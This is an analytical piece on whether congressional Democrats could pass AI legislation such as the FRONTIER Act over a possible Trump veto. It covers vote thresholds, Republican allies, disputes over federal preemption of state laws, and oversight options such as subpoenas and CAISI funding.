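The House can pass a bill with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

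Some Republicans might join the Democrats. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills both have Republican sponsors, and Moran is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members. But the Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had not reached a clear consensus on preemption or on which ideas belong in a final bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he thought this would be hard to reconcile with what Democratic voters want.

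The November revision makes this harder. The White House and the industry wanted Congress to displace state laws, and Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that doing so would take a bipartisan compromise. A federal minimum gives the White House and the industry much less in exchange for the new duties on developers. It may win over Democrats who opposed the draft, but it gives Trump less reason to sign.

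Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature. In January, committee chairs will be able to subpoena the evidence behind Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. In June, House members could only ask for it. Democrats can also seek more money for CAISI through annual spending bills, although Trump has to sign those. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

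If the FRONTIER Act became law, Trump's Commerce Secretary, not someone chosen by Democrats, would issue the emergency orders. He would also appoint the Under Secretary who advises him, and the bill does not require the Senate to confirm that appointment.
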